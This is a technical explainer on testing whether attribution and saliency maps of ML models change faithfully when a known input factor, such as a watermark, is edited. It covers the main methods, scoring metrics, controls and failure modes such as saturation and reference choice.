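# Do attribution maps follow the factor that changed? Scoring post-hoc explanations and testing their faithfulness

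## What attribution maps are and when they should change

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, gives each part of a machine-learning model's input a score meant to measure how much that part mattered to the output. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or regions, and the scores usually appear as a heat map laid over the picture. For a text model, the parts are words or fragments of words. The maps discussed here are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method computes them after the model is trained and plays no part in the prediction. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a model. In medical imaging, a map might show a doctor which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

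Checking an attribution map is harder than producing one because the correct scores aren't known. Making a known change to the input provides a partial check. Suppose we have a photograph of a horse with a watermark in one corner, and a copy without the watermark. If the classifier's score for "horse" is lower for the copy, a map that describes the classifier should give that corner less credit in the copy than in the original. If the score is the same for both, the map should give the corner no credit even when the watermark is present.

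The watermark is a factor, meaning a property of the input that we can name and vary while holding the rest fixed. A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ in only one factor, or as close to that as editing allows. The factor effect is the change in the model's output between the two inputs. A change in the map is factor-aligned if it matches the factor effect in place, direction and size. "Factor-aligned" is a descriptive label rather than a standard term, because researchers still score the match in several ways.

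### Eight ways to compute a map

Let $f(x)$ be the model's output on an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and let $a_i$ be the score that a method gives to part $i$. The output has to be a single number. For a model with many classes, $f(x)$ is usually the raw score for one class, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. Using the raw score or the probability can lead to different explanations, because the probability of "horse" can rise when the scores for other animals fall, even if the raw score for "horse" stays the same.

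The plain gradient is the simplest method. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance, and treated a deep network as roughly linear close to the image in question:

$$a_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A high score marks a pixel where a tiny change would move the output a lot.

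Gradient times input multiplies that slope, with its sign kept, by the value of the pixel:

$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

People who work with linear models have long multiplied coefficients by feature values to see what drove a prediction, and attribution maps extend this practice to neural networks. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, the scores add up properly only when the model is linear.

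Integrated gradients repairs the sum. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, begin at a reference input $r$, an "empty" input such as a black image, move in a straight line to the real one, and accumulate the gradient on the way:

$$a_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to $f(x) - f(r)$, a property called completeness. In practice, approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. The method's inventors derived it from axioms and argued that it was the only method of its kind. Others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new sets of axioms that only this method satisfies within a class of methods.

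Grad-CAM works on an inner layer. A convolutional network, the standard design for images when these methods appeared, holds in each such layer a stack of grids $A^k$, and each grid records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid by its average gradient over the $Z$ grid positions and add the grids up:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

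ReLU, the rectified linear unit, sets negative numbers to zero, so only evidence in favour of the class remains. The last grid in the networks used was 14 by 14 cells, so the map is coarse when stretched over a whole photograph.

Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, alters the backward pass that computes gradients. At each ReLU inside the network, let $z$ be the number that came in during the prediction and $g$ the signal arriving from the layer above on the way back. The signal passed down is

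$$g' = g \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[g > 0]$$

where each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. An ordinary gradient has only the condition on $z$. The extra condition discards every negative signal and gives sharper pictures, but the result is no longer a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues point out themselves.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity to share out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the whole of $f(x)$ at the top and divide it among the units below, layer by layer, so that the total never changes. Unit $k$, with relevance $R_k$, sends to unit $i$ below it the amount

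$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where, in this formula only, $a_i$ is a unit's activation and $w_{ik}$ the weight of the connection. Keeping the total constant is a weak demand. Bach and colleagues give a rule that satisfies it and still hands every input the same sign as the prediction, including inputs that counted against it. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a different objection: two networks that compute the same function can receive different LRP maps. Sarpong and Commey think the standard rules escape this in certain architectures.

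SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, reveal the features one at a time, note how far each moves the expectation, and average over every possible order:

$$a_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

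Occlusion needs no gradients at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. As a score for a patch $p$:

$$a_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

In one of their photographs, of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face turned the prediction into "tennis ball".

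### A model small enough to do by hand

Suppose a toy horse detector takes two numbers from each photograph: $x_1$, how horse-like the central shape is, and $x_2$, how strongly a watermark shows in the corner. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 3x_2$$

The counterfactual pair is $(1, 0)$, a horse without a watermark, and $(1, 1)$, the same horse with one. The outputs are 2 and 5, so the factor effect is 3. For SHAP we also need averages over the training photographs. Suppose these are 0.5 for the shape and 0.2 for the watermark, and that the two are independent.

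| Method | Map without watermark | Map with watermark | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Integrated gradients, reference (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| LRP | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Occlusion, covering with 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| SHAP | (1, −0.6) | (1, 2.4) | (0, 3) |

The slope is the same everywhere on the integrated gradients path, so the watermark's score is $(1 - 0) \times 3 = 3$. LRP divides the output of 5 in the ratio 2 to 3. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP is the weight times the feature's difference from its average, here $3 \times (1 - 0.2) = 2.4$. Guided backpropagation returns the plain gradient because the model has no ReLU, and Grad-CAM cannot be applied because the model has no convolutional layer.

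The plain gradient is the same for both photographs, even though the output more than doubled. It correctly measures the model's sensitivity to the watermark, which is equal in both, but it doesn't measure how much the watermark contributed to either output.

SHAP gives the missing watermark a score of −0.6, because its absence pulls the output below that of an average photograph, while integrated gradients gives it zero. The scores differ because the methods use different starting points, but someone comparing one map from each could mistake this for conflicting evidence about the model. In a linear model, the starting point cancels when one map is subtracted from another made by the same method.

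That convenience disappears when features interact. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f = x_1 x_2$, in which each feature affects the output only when the other is nonzero. Moving from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ raises the output from 0 to 1. With reference $(0, 0)$, the integrated gradients attributions go from $(0, 0)$ to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, so half of the change is assigned to $x_1$, which stayed the same. With reference $(1, 0)$, all of it is assigned to $x_2$. The total is correct in both cases. Whether the even split is a mistake depends on what one wanted to know, since the watermark would have had no effect without the horse, but a test that requires the change to appear only on the feature that changed will penalize it.

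### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. A map that highlights the horse is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the classifier relied on the watermark. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this combination possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on a convincing but wrong explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

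They want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement entirely. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Human-drawn labels don't solve this, since they record what the model ought to have used. Improved performance by users is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model works.

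Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will be faithful everywhere. Explanations simplify, so a critic can always find an input where one goes wrong. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses this graded view, and requires any check to be able to refute the explanation as well as support it.

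They did not give a formal definition. Two years later, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) still found papers that used different words for the same property and the same word for different ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition with two conditions. The definition starts from a fixed family of interventions (deliberate changes to the input or to the model's internal variables) and a fixed tolerance $\xi$.

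- Agreement: the scores predict what each intervention does to the output. If $\Delta f$ is the change one observes on running the model again and $\widehat{\Delta f}$ the change the scores imply, then $|\Delta f - \widehat{\Delta f}| \le \xi$.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the altered states. If it has not, the observed change may only show how the model behaves on an off-distribution input, one unlike anything it was trained on.

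In the linear toy model, integrated gradients with a zero reference satisfies the agreement condition exactly. The watermark scores 3, and removing it lowers the output by 3. In the product model, the watermark scores ½, but removing it lowers the output by 1.

The definition suits counterfactual pairs because the edit to the factor is the intervention and the factor effect is $\Delta f$. However, it comes from Guide Labs, a company that was presenting its own model. That model trains on text with words masked out, so it treats a missing word as an ordinary input. Most image classifiers are not trained on masked inputs, which makes the validity condition harder to meet. A competent repainting of a wall probably comes closer to meeting it than a grey square does.

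### Four cases

In a test with a counterfactual pair, the experimenter changes a factor, which changes the input and may change the model's output, and the attribution method then produces a new map. Each step can go wrong. Erasing a watermark may leave a smudge, so that more than the factor has changed. The model's output may not depend on the factor. And because the method uses the image as well as the model, new pixels can change the map without changing the output. Real outputs nearly always shift a little, but if we simplify and say that the output either responds or doesn't, and that the map either changes or doesn't, there are four possible outcomes.

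When the output responds to a changed factor, a faithful map should change too, but a change alone doesn't show that the map is faithful. When a watermark appears in the corner of a horse image, for example, the horse might gain credit or the corner might lose credit. The map has to change in the right place, in the right direction and by the right amount, and measuring this is a separate topic.

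**The output changes but the map stays the same.** This is a failure, and the plain gradient in the table is an example. It is a milder failure than a map that leaves the corner blank in both photographs, which would give no sign of the watermark's effect. The gradient gives the corner a high score both times, so a reader would at least learn that the model is sensitive there.

**The output does not change but the map does.** This is usually a failure too, because the map now attributes the output to something that did not affect it. There are two exceptions. If the horse moves to the left, the map should move with it even though the score is unchanged. The map should also change when the effects of two inputs cancel. In the linear toy model, raising $x_1$ by 3 and lowering $x_2$ by 2 leaves the output unchanged, but the integrated-gradients scores correctly shift by +6 and −6. A map that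 kept only the sizes of the scores, or only the positive ones, would not show that these shifts cancel.

**The output does not respond and the map stays the same.** This is the correct behaviour, but it is easy to achieve. A blank map also stays the same, as does a map that wrongly credits the corner in both photographs, so one has to check how much credit the factor gets as well as whether the credit moves. Passing this case counts in a method's favour only if its maps also change properly on pairs where the output does respond.

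### Three questions about a factor

People who ask whether a watermark "matters" may mean whether it is informative about the label, whether the model's function uses it, or whether it determined this particular output. These questions can have different answers.

Whether the watermark is informative about the label depends only on the data, so one can check it without a model. If a single photographer took most of the horse pictures and stamped every one, the watermark predicts "horse" very well, but a classifier with $f = 2x_1$ still does not use it. Looking inside a model does not necessarily show whether it uses the watermark, because, as Madsen and colleagues point out, one can often read information off a network's internal activations even when the network makes no use of it. A model can also use a feature that carries no information about the label, called a suppressor, to cancel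 noise in another feature.

SHAP can address either of these two questions, depending on how one fills in the unknown features. Suppose again that $f = 2x_1$, and that watermark and horse always occur together, each in half of the training photographs. The average output is 1. For a photograph with both, learning that there is a horse raises the expected output to 2, and so does learning that there is a watermark, because one implies the other. Whichever comes first gets the credit, so on average each gets ½. If one instead fills in the unknown feature independently of the known one, the horse gets 1 and the watermark 0. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional expectation, which gives the even split, and then assume independence as one way to make the computation practical. Researchers still disagree about which version is right. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues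 recommend the independent version for almost all uses, while Aas and colleagues object that it runs the model on combinations that never occur. If the question is what the function uses, the watermark's ½ is wrong, and it violates an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity (b), which requires that a variable get zero if the function does not depend on it.

We can test whether the function uses a factor by changing that factor across many inputs and watching the outputs. This measures the model's overall reliance on the factor, but not whether the factor matters in a single photograph. In the product model, $f = x_1 x_2$, the watermark matters a great deal in general and not at all in a picture with $x_1 = 0$. The opposite confusion arises with $f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, an example from Sundararajan and colleagues. Going from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ raises the output from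 0 to 1, and $x$ must account for the change because it is the only feature. But the plain gradient falls from 1 to zero, because the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the score falls while the output rises.

What "decided" means also depends on whether the output is the score or the label. The linear toy model gives the watermarked photograph a score of 5, with 3 from the watermark and 2 from the horse. If the model answers "horse" whenever the score exceeds 1, removing the watermark lowers the score to 2 but doesn't change the answer. If the cut-off is 4, removing the watermark does change the answer. An experiment that records only labels would therefore find no effect with the first cut-off and a complete reversal with the second, even though the scoring function and the pair of photographs are the same. A map of the raw score would be identical in both cases.

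## How to score a map against a known factor change

No standard score exists for factor-aligned change, but most of the parts needed for one appear in image benchmarks, audits of language models and work on software testing. The procedure below combines them. The first steps are to make a counterfactual pair, measure the factor effect, compute a map for each image and put the two maps on a common scale. The last step is to check whether the map changed where the factor is, and by an amount that fits the factor effect.

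### The pair and the factor effect

Let $x^0$ be the photograph without the watermark and $x^1$ the copy with it. Editing a photograph is better than looking for two existing ones that get different predictions. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) argues that two existing images may also differ in things that merely accompany the factor, and comparing them can't separate those things from the factor itself.

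The edit should be local, so that the change falls within a known region $R$. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) include in $R$ every place where any version of the edit could have appeared, because a model can also use the absence of a feature as evidence. If images of horses always have a watermark along the top edge and images of cars have one along the bottom, a model can recognise a car by its bare top edge, and a map that highlights that edge is correct. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier tests, including Yang and Kim's BAM benchmark, for overlooking this.

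Editing tools sometimes alter pixels outside $R$. To check whether those changes affect the output, one can copy only $R$ from $x^1$ into $x^0$ and see whether the output moves as much as it does with the full edit. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) tests maps in a similar way, replacing the pixels a map marks with those of the partner image because deleting them would create an off-distribution input.

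The factor effect is

$$\Delta f = f(x^1) - f(x^0)$$

where $f$ should be the model's score rather than its final label. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found an effect that labels nearly hide. They swapped the gender in 4,472 short biographies and asked a language model whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Making a biography female lowered the score for "professor" relative to "nurse" by about half a unit. But scores varied so much between biographies that a shift of this size rarely changed the answer. The swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than harmless rewording did.

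### Two maps on one scale

Both maps need the same method, output class and reference input. The image $x^0$ is an appealing reference for integrated gradients because it shows what the image would look like without the factor. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes references of this kind for medical images. Matching the reference to the edit can also greatly improve agreement with measured effects. *FlyHack* (2026) scores connections rather than pixels, in a network built on the wiring of a fly's visual system. Integrated gradients with a zero reference had a rank correlation of 0.218 with the measured effect of putting counterfactual values into each connection. With a counterfactual reference, the correlation was 0.638.

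For scoring pairs, though, this choice of reference makes the score uninformative. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's score by $x_i - r_i$, which is zero wherever the edit left the image unchanged, so all the attribution falls inside $R$ whatever the model does. For a similar reason, *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026), which introduces a method called DECAF, separately lists a competing method that queries the same patch deletions as the evaluation. Using one fixed reference, such as a black image, for both maps avoids the problem.

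The usual way to put maps on a common scale is the region share:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |a_i(x)|}{\sum_i |a_i(x)|}, \qquad \Delta s = s(x^1) - s(x^0)$$

Zhou and colleagues use $s$, which they call "attribution percentage", and note that a random map's score equals the fraction of the image that $R$ covers. A share of 40% is therefore no better than a random map's if $R$ fills 40% of the image. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the share by the area fraction, so a score of 1 means that pixels in $R$ receive, on average, as much attribution as the average pixel in the image.

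A share can change without any change in the part it describes. When the watermark appeared in the linear toy model, the horse's integrated-gradients score stayed the same, but its share fell from 100% to 40%. In the same way, the corner's share can rise just because the rest of the map has faded. It helps to keep the plain signed sum as well:

$$A(x) = \sum_{i \in R} a_i(x), \qquad \Delta A = A(x^1) - A(x^0)$$

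### Place, direction and size

With $\Delta a_i = a_i(x^1) - a_i(x^0)$ for each pixel, place is the part of the total change that falls inside the region:

$$\text{place} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |\Delta a_i|}{\sum_i |\Delta a_i|}$$

This score equals 1 if nothing outside $R$ changed, and roughly the fraction of the image that $R$ covers if the change is scattered at random. Integrated gradients scores 1 in the linear toy model and ½ in the product model, because half of the change in attribution in the product model was on the horse.

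Direction is the fraction of pairs in which $\Delta A$ and $\Delta f$ have the same sign, excluding pairs with a negligible factor effect. If the watermark lowers the score for "horse", the corner's signed sum should fall. Grad-CAM can't pass this test because it has no negative scores, so it can at most leave the corner blank for such a watermark.

Size needs many pairs. Rank the $m$ pairs by $\Delta f$ and again by $\Delta A$, and let $d_j$ be the difference between the two ranks of pair $j$. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

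$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. Ranks are useful because gradients and SHAP values have different units. If a method's attributions are unsigned, one can rank by $|\Delta f|$ and $\Delta s$ instead.

The pairs can come from applying the same edit to many photographs, or from applying it to one photograph at several strengths. Zhou and colleagues used five levels of visibility for each edit, for example watermark text from 7 to 15 pixels high, and kept $R$ the same at every level so that the shares stayed comparable.

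A stricter size test is possible for methods with completeness. If both maps use the same reference $r$, their totals are $f(x^1) - f(r)$ and $f(x^0) - f(r)$, so the changes over the whole image add up to $\Delta f$. Therefore

$$\Delta f - \Delta A = \sum_{i \notin R} \Delta a_i$$

Any difference between the factor effect and the change in the corner's attribution appears as a change in attribution elsewhere in the picture. Some of that change may belong there, as in the product model.

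### Controls

A map can do well on all three scores for reasons unrelated to the model's use of the watermark. Four controls each rule out a different one of these reasons.

A harmless edit of similar size serves as a control for general sensitivity to editing. Yang and colleagues make the case for this control in their study of counterfactual prompting, in which researchers change one thing in a text and observe how a language model's answer changes. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first result doesn't by itself show sensitivity to gender. Their explanation is that one can't change the gender in a text without also changing words, and models react to changed words.

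They then repeated an earlier study, MedPerturb, which had reported that patients' gender and writing style sway medical advice from language models. When they compared these edits with paraphrases that changed a similar fraction of the text, only 5 of 120 statistical tests were significant, all for an exaggeratedly colourful style in the smaller of two models. Matching the size of the edit mattered, because on one triage question the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases altered more of the text. The comparison could also detect a real effect, since swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers to "Is this patient male?" However, a paraphrase may shift the meaning slightly, which makes an effect of the tested edit harder to detect, so a null result doesn't prove that gender has no effect.

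Yang and colleagues measured only outputs, but the argument applies equally to maps. For a watermark, the harmless edit could be a meaningless smudge of the same area and contrast in the same corner. For each pair, one subtracts the smudge's effects on the output and the map from the watermark's.

Repeating the test on a model that ignores the factor shows whether the map changes simply because the pixels changed. The simplest way to get such a model is to train the same network on photographs in which the watermark is equally common in every class, as Clark and colleagues did for one of their comparison models. This model's factor effect still needs to be measured, because a network may use an uninformative watermark as a suppressor. Zhou and colleagues also recommend the opposite check, a "dry run" on a model guaranteed to use a known feature, before applying the method to the model of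 interest.

A model-free map shows how much of the score one can get from the images alone. Clark and colleagues use an edge detector and the raw image. The difference $x^1 - x^0$ is even simpler and gets a perfect score for place. As *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* explains, a difference image shows where two pictures differ, but not which differences influenced the prediction. If an attribution method does no better than these model-free maps, its score is not evidence that it describes the model.

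Comparing the corner region $R$ with random regions of the same shape elsewhere in the image tests whether the attribution change is specific to $R$. If $|\Delta a_i|$ is as large on average in twenty random regions as in $R$, it isn't. This control can't detect a map that responds to the new pixels, since those are only in $R$.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a watermark covers 5% of a photograph. One network learned from data in which the watermark went with horses, and a control network learned from data in which it went with nothing. We add the watermark at three strengths and record how the corner's region share changes, in percentage points. The quantity of interest is

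$$\Delta s_{\text{net}} = \Delta s_{\text{reliant}} - \Delta s_{\text{control}}$$

| Watermark strength | Factor effect, reliant model | Share change, reliant model | Factor effect, control model | Share change, control model | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | +0.6 | +4 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| Two thirds | +1.3 | +9 | 0 | +9 | 0 |
| Full | +2.0 | +13 | 0 | +13 | 0 |

In the reliant model's map, the corner gains credit each time, and the rank correlation between factor effect and share change is exactly 1. But the control model's map changes by the same amounts, even though its output doesn't respond to the watermark at all. The correlation came from the watermark's growing contrast, which happened to rise with the factor effect. If the control's changes had been 1, 2 and 3 points, net changes of 3, 7 and 10 would have remained, which would be some evidence for the method.

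The subtraction is rough because two networks differ in more than their use of a watermark, so one should train several of each from different random starts. A net change of zero in the share can also hide a difference in the signed sum. In the control model, the changes in integrated gradients must sum to zero over the image because the output didn't change. The corner's share can still rise. If some watermark pixels gain 3 and others lose 3, the changes sum to zero, but their absolute values sum to 6.

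### Factors without a location

All of this assumes that the factor is confined to part of the image. If the edit darkens the entire photograph, $R$ is the entire photograph, and the region share is 100% before and after the edit for any map. Completeness doesn't help either, because it guarantees that the total attribution changes by $\Delta f$ however the method distributes it.

Size poses a similar difficulty. Suppose a model tells horses from ponies by how large the animal looks, and we enlarge the animal. A map might highlight its outline, its whole body, or the fence behind it that gives the scale, and none of these is plainly wrong. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that attribution shows which regions a model uses but not what information it takes from them, so people have to guess. They may favour features with a specific location. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map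 Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw saliency maps mentioned legs, tails and outlines more often, and colour and background less often, than those who did not. The study suggests showing measures of overall brightness or contrast beside the map.

Researchers have found two ways around the problem. Clark and colleagues give lightness a place among the input's channels instead of among its pixels. Their networks receive each image as hue, lightness and saturation ($H$, $L$ and $S$) in place of red, green and blue, and the score compares the lightness channel with the average channel:

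$$\frac{\sum_i |a_i^{L}|}{\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_i \big(|a_i^{H}| + |a_i^{L}| + |a_i^{S}|\big)}$$

A value of 1 means that lightness gets average credit, and 3 means that it gets all the credit. The score only works for networks that take their input in this form, and there is no channel for size. Zhou and colleagues instead edit only part of a photograph, by dimming the centre or shifting the hue in one stripe. This restores a region to score, but a model that reacts to a strangely coloured stripe may react differently to a change of hue over the whole scene.

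### Choices that change the result

Taking absolute values can hide a real effect. In the linear toy model, suppose half of the training photographs carry the watermark, so its average is 0.5. Its SHAP value is then $3 \times (0 - 0.5) = -1.5$ without the watermark and $+1.5$ with it, while the horse's is 1 in both cases. The watermark's share of the absolute attribution is 60% in both maps, so $\Delta s$ is zero even though the factor effect is 3. The signed sum does change by 3.

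Normalising each map by its own largest score causes a similar problem, because every map then has a bright spot, even when nothing in the image mattered. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) uses one scale for all images, so a map can have no bright spots.

In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) measured how two other choices, the threshold and the form of the target, affect the score. Their targets were objects, such as tumours in brain scans, rather than edits. They made four targets from each object's outline: the filled region, its boundary, a bounding box and a point. They scored four methods against each target, first with the full maps and then with only the strongest tenth of the pixels. One of their full-map measures is the region share.

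Thresholding alone reversed the order of methods. On the brain scans, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, scored better than plain Grad-CAM for all four targets when the maps were complete, but worse for all four when only the strongest tenth of each map was kept. On synthetic three-dimensional shapes, thresholding moved integrated gradients from the best average score over the four targets to the worst.

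The form of the target also affected the scores. On flat synthetic shapes with full maps, Grad-CAM did better than Guided Grad-CAM when the target was a point (standardised scores of 0.47 and −0.39), but much worse when it was a boundary (−0.69 and 0.93). Karagoz and colleagues also ranked the four targets by how well each method matched them. Agreement between the rankings with and without the threshold, on a scale from −1 to 1, ranged from 0.67 for the flat shapes to −0.17 for chest scans.

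In a paired test, the edit supplies the target, but scorers still have some choice about which pixels to count. For a watermark, Clark and colleagues count only the pixels of the logo and its lettering, while Zhou and colleagues count the whole rectangle in which the text could appear. A coarse Grad-CAM map can't trace lettering, so it will tend to score higher with the rectangle.

### Two related scores

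Software engineers often have to test a program without knowing the right output. In metamorphic testing, they check whether the outputs for related inputs have the right relation to each other. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, apply this to models that predict house prices and wine quality from tables of features. The relation closest to the size score is proportional response. Take the two features with the highest attribution, raise each in turn by the same amount, and see whether

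$$\frac{|\Delta f_1|}{|\Delta f_2|} \approx \frac{|a_1|}{|a_2|}$$

within a tolerance. On the housing data, SHAP violated this in 51% of cases and LIME, which fits a simple model around each input, in 33%. On the wine data the figures were 70% and 69%. The order of the scores held up better. Rank correlations between attribution and output change were 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on housing, and about 0.3 for both on wine, where random scores would give zero. Low scores were not a reliable sign of irrelevance: changing a low-scoring feature still moved the prediction or the explanation noticeably in 26% to 33% of cases.

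Spieker and colleagues treat a violation as a reason to investigate rather than proof of a fault, and the linear toy model shows why. The watermark's SHAP value is 2.4 times the horse's, but raising the watermark changes the output only 1.5 times as much as raising the horse by the same amount. The SHAP values are correct, but they measure contributions relative to an average photograph, while the relation measures slope. A paired test avoids this mismatch because adding the watermark changes both its SHAP value and the output by 3.

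Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, ask whether methods work backwards from the output to a justification, a fault they call explanatory inversion. They perturb each feature and compute two quantities. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the average correlation between the change in a feature's attribution and the change in the output. $F$ is the average size of the output change, with each feature weighted by its attribution. The inversion score, for which lower is better, is by default

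$$IS = \sqrt{\frac{R_{\text{out}}^2 + (1 - F)^2}{2}}$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is almost the same as the size score in a paired test, but here a high value counts against the method. The paper is inconsistent about this, because its definition of $R_{\text{out}}$ associates a higher value with less inversion, while the formula does the reverse. The formula's version is hard to accept because, in the linear toy model, the integrated-gradients score of a perturbed feature changes by exactly as much as the output. $R_{\text{out}}$ is therefore 1 and $IS$ can't fall below 0.71, even though the map is correct. $F$ is also a problem as written, because it is in the units of the output and has no upper limit. The two quantities are easier to interpret separately.

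In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a network to tell circles from squares, then added a bright pixel to the corner of every square at test time only. The inversion score rose from 46 to 63 out of 100 for SHAP and from 44 to 54 for integrated gradients. They interpreted this as false credit, arguing that the network never learned to use the pixel. But a network can respond to something that was absent from its training, so that conclusion requires first comparing the network's outputs with and without the pixel.

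## How the methods themselves can lose the deciding variable

A map can miss a factor even when the edit is clean, the factor effect is large and the reference input is fixed. The fault is then in how the method computes the map. Researchers have found several such faults, and a method that avoids one often has another.

### Saturation

A gradient measures what a tiny further change would do. Once a feature has pushed the output as far as it will go, the gradient falls to zero, and the feature that decided the output gets no credit. Consider a horse detector whose output can't exceed 1:

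$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - 2x_2)$$

Adding a watermark to a photograph with no horse moves the input from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The watermark alone raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient falls from $(1, 2)$ to $(0, 0)$, so a paired test would show the watermark's gradient changing in the wrong direction. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because the gradient at $(0, 1)$ is zero.

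Sundararajan and colleagues point out that guided backpropagation has the same fault, because it sends nothing back through a ReLU that is off. They count LRP among the methods that solve the problem. However, *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that basic LRP reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks, so it can saturate too.

Integrated gradients gets this example right. With a reference of $(0, 0)$, the slope for the watermark is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the watermark scores 1. Occlusion also gives it 1. But if the photograph contains both a horse and a watermark, covering either one leaves the output at 1, so occlusion scores both zero. Integrated gradients gives the horse ⅓ and the watermark ⅔.

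In this formula, the flat part of the path adds nothing to the scores. Real networks are rarely that flat, so small, irregular gradients can add up over a long stretch. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines how the saturated part of the path affects the scores, and *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) proposes computing attributions where the model makes its decision.

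### Input values and reference inputs

Multiplying the gradient by the input favours bright pixels. If two pixels both have a slope of 3, gradient times input scores a pixel of brightness 0.9 at 2.7 and one of brightness 0.1 at 0.3. A black pixel always scores 0, so the method misses a black watermark however much the model relies on it. Integrated gradients with a black reference also scores the watermark at 0, but with a lighter reference the score can be nonzero.

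Suppose $x_2$ is now the brightness of the corner, which is 1 for bare sky and 0 for a black watermark, and let $f = 2x_1 + 3(1 - x_2)$. In a photograph of a horse, adding the watermark raises the output from 2 to 5. The integrated-gradients map depends on the reference brightness for the corner:

| Reference for the corner | Map without watermark | Map with watermark | Corner's region share |
|---|---|---|---|
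| Black (0) | (2, −3) | (2, 0) | falls from 60% to 0% |
| White (1) | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | rises from 0% to 60% |

The corner's signed score rises by 3 with either reference, which matches the factor effect. But with the black reference, someone who saw only the watermarked photograph would conclude that the corner didn't matter. The region share also moves in the wrong direction, because bare sky counts as evidence against a horse when compared with a black corner.

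SHAP and occlusion can also miss a feature whose value matches the baseline they compare it with. In a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives zero to any feature at its average value. Covering a grey patch with a square of the same grey leaves the image unchanged, so occlusion gives that patch zero too.

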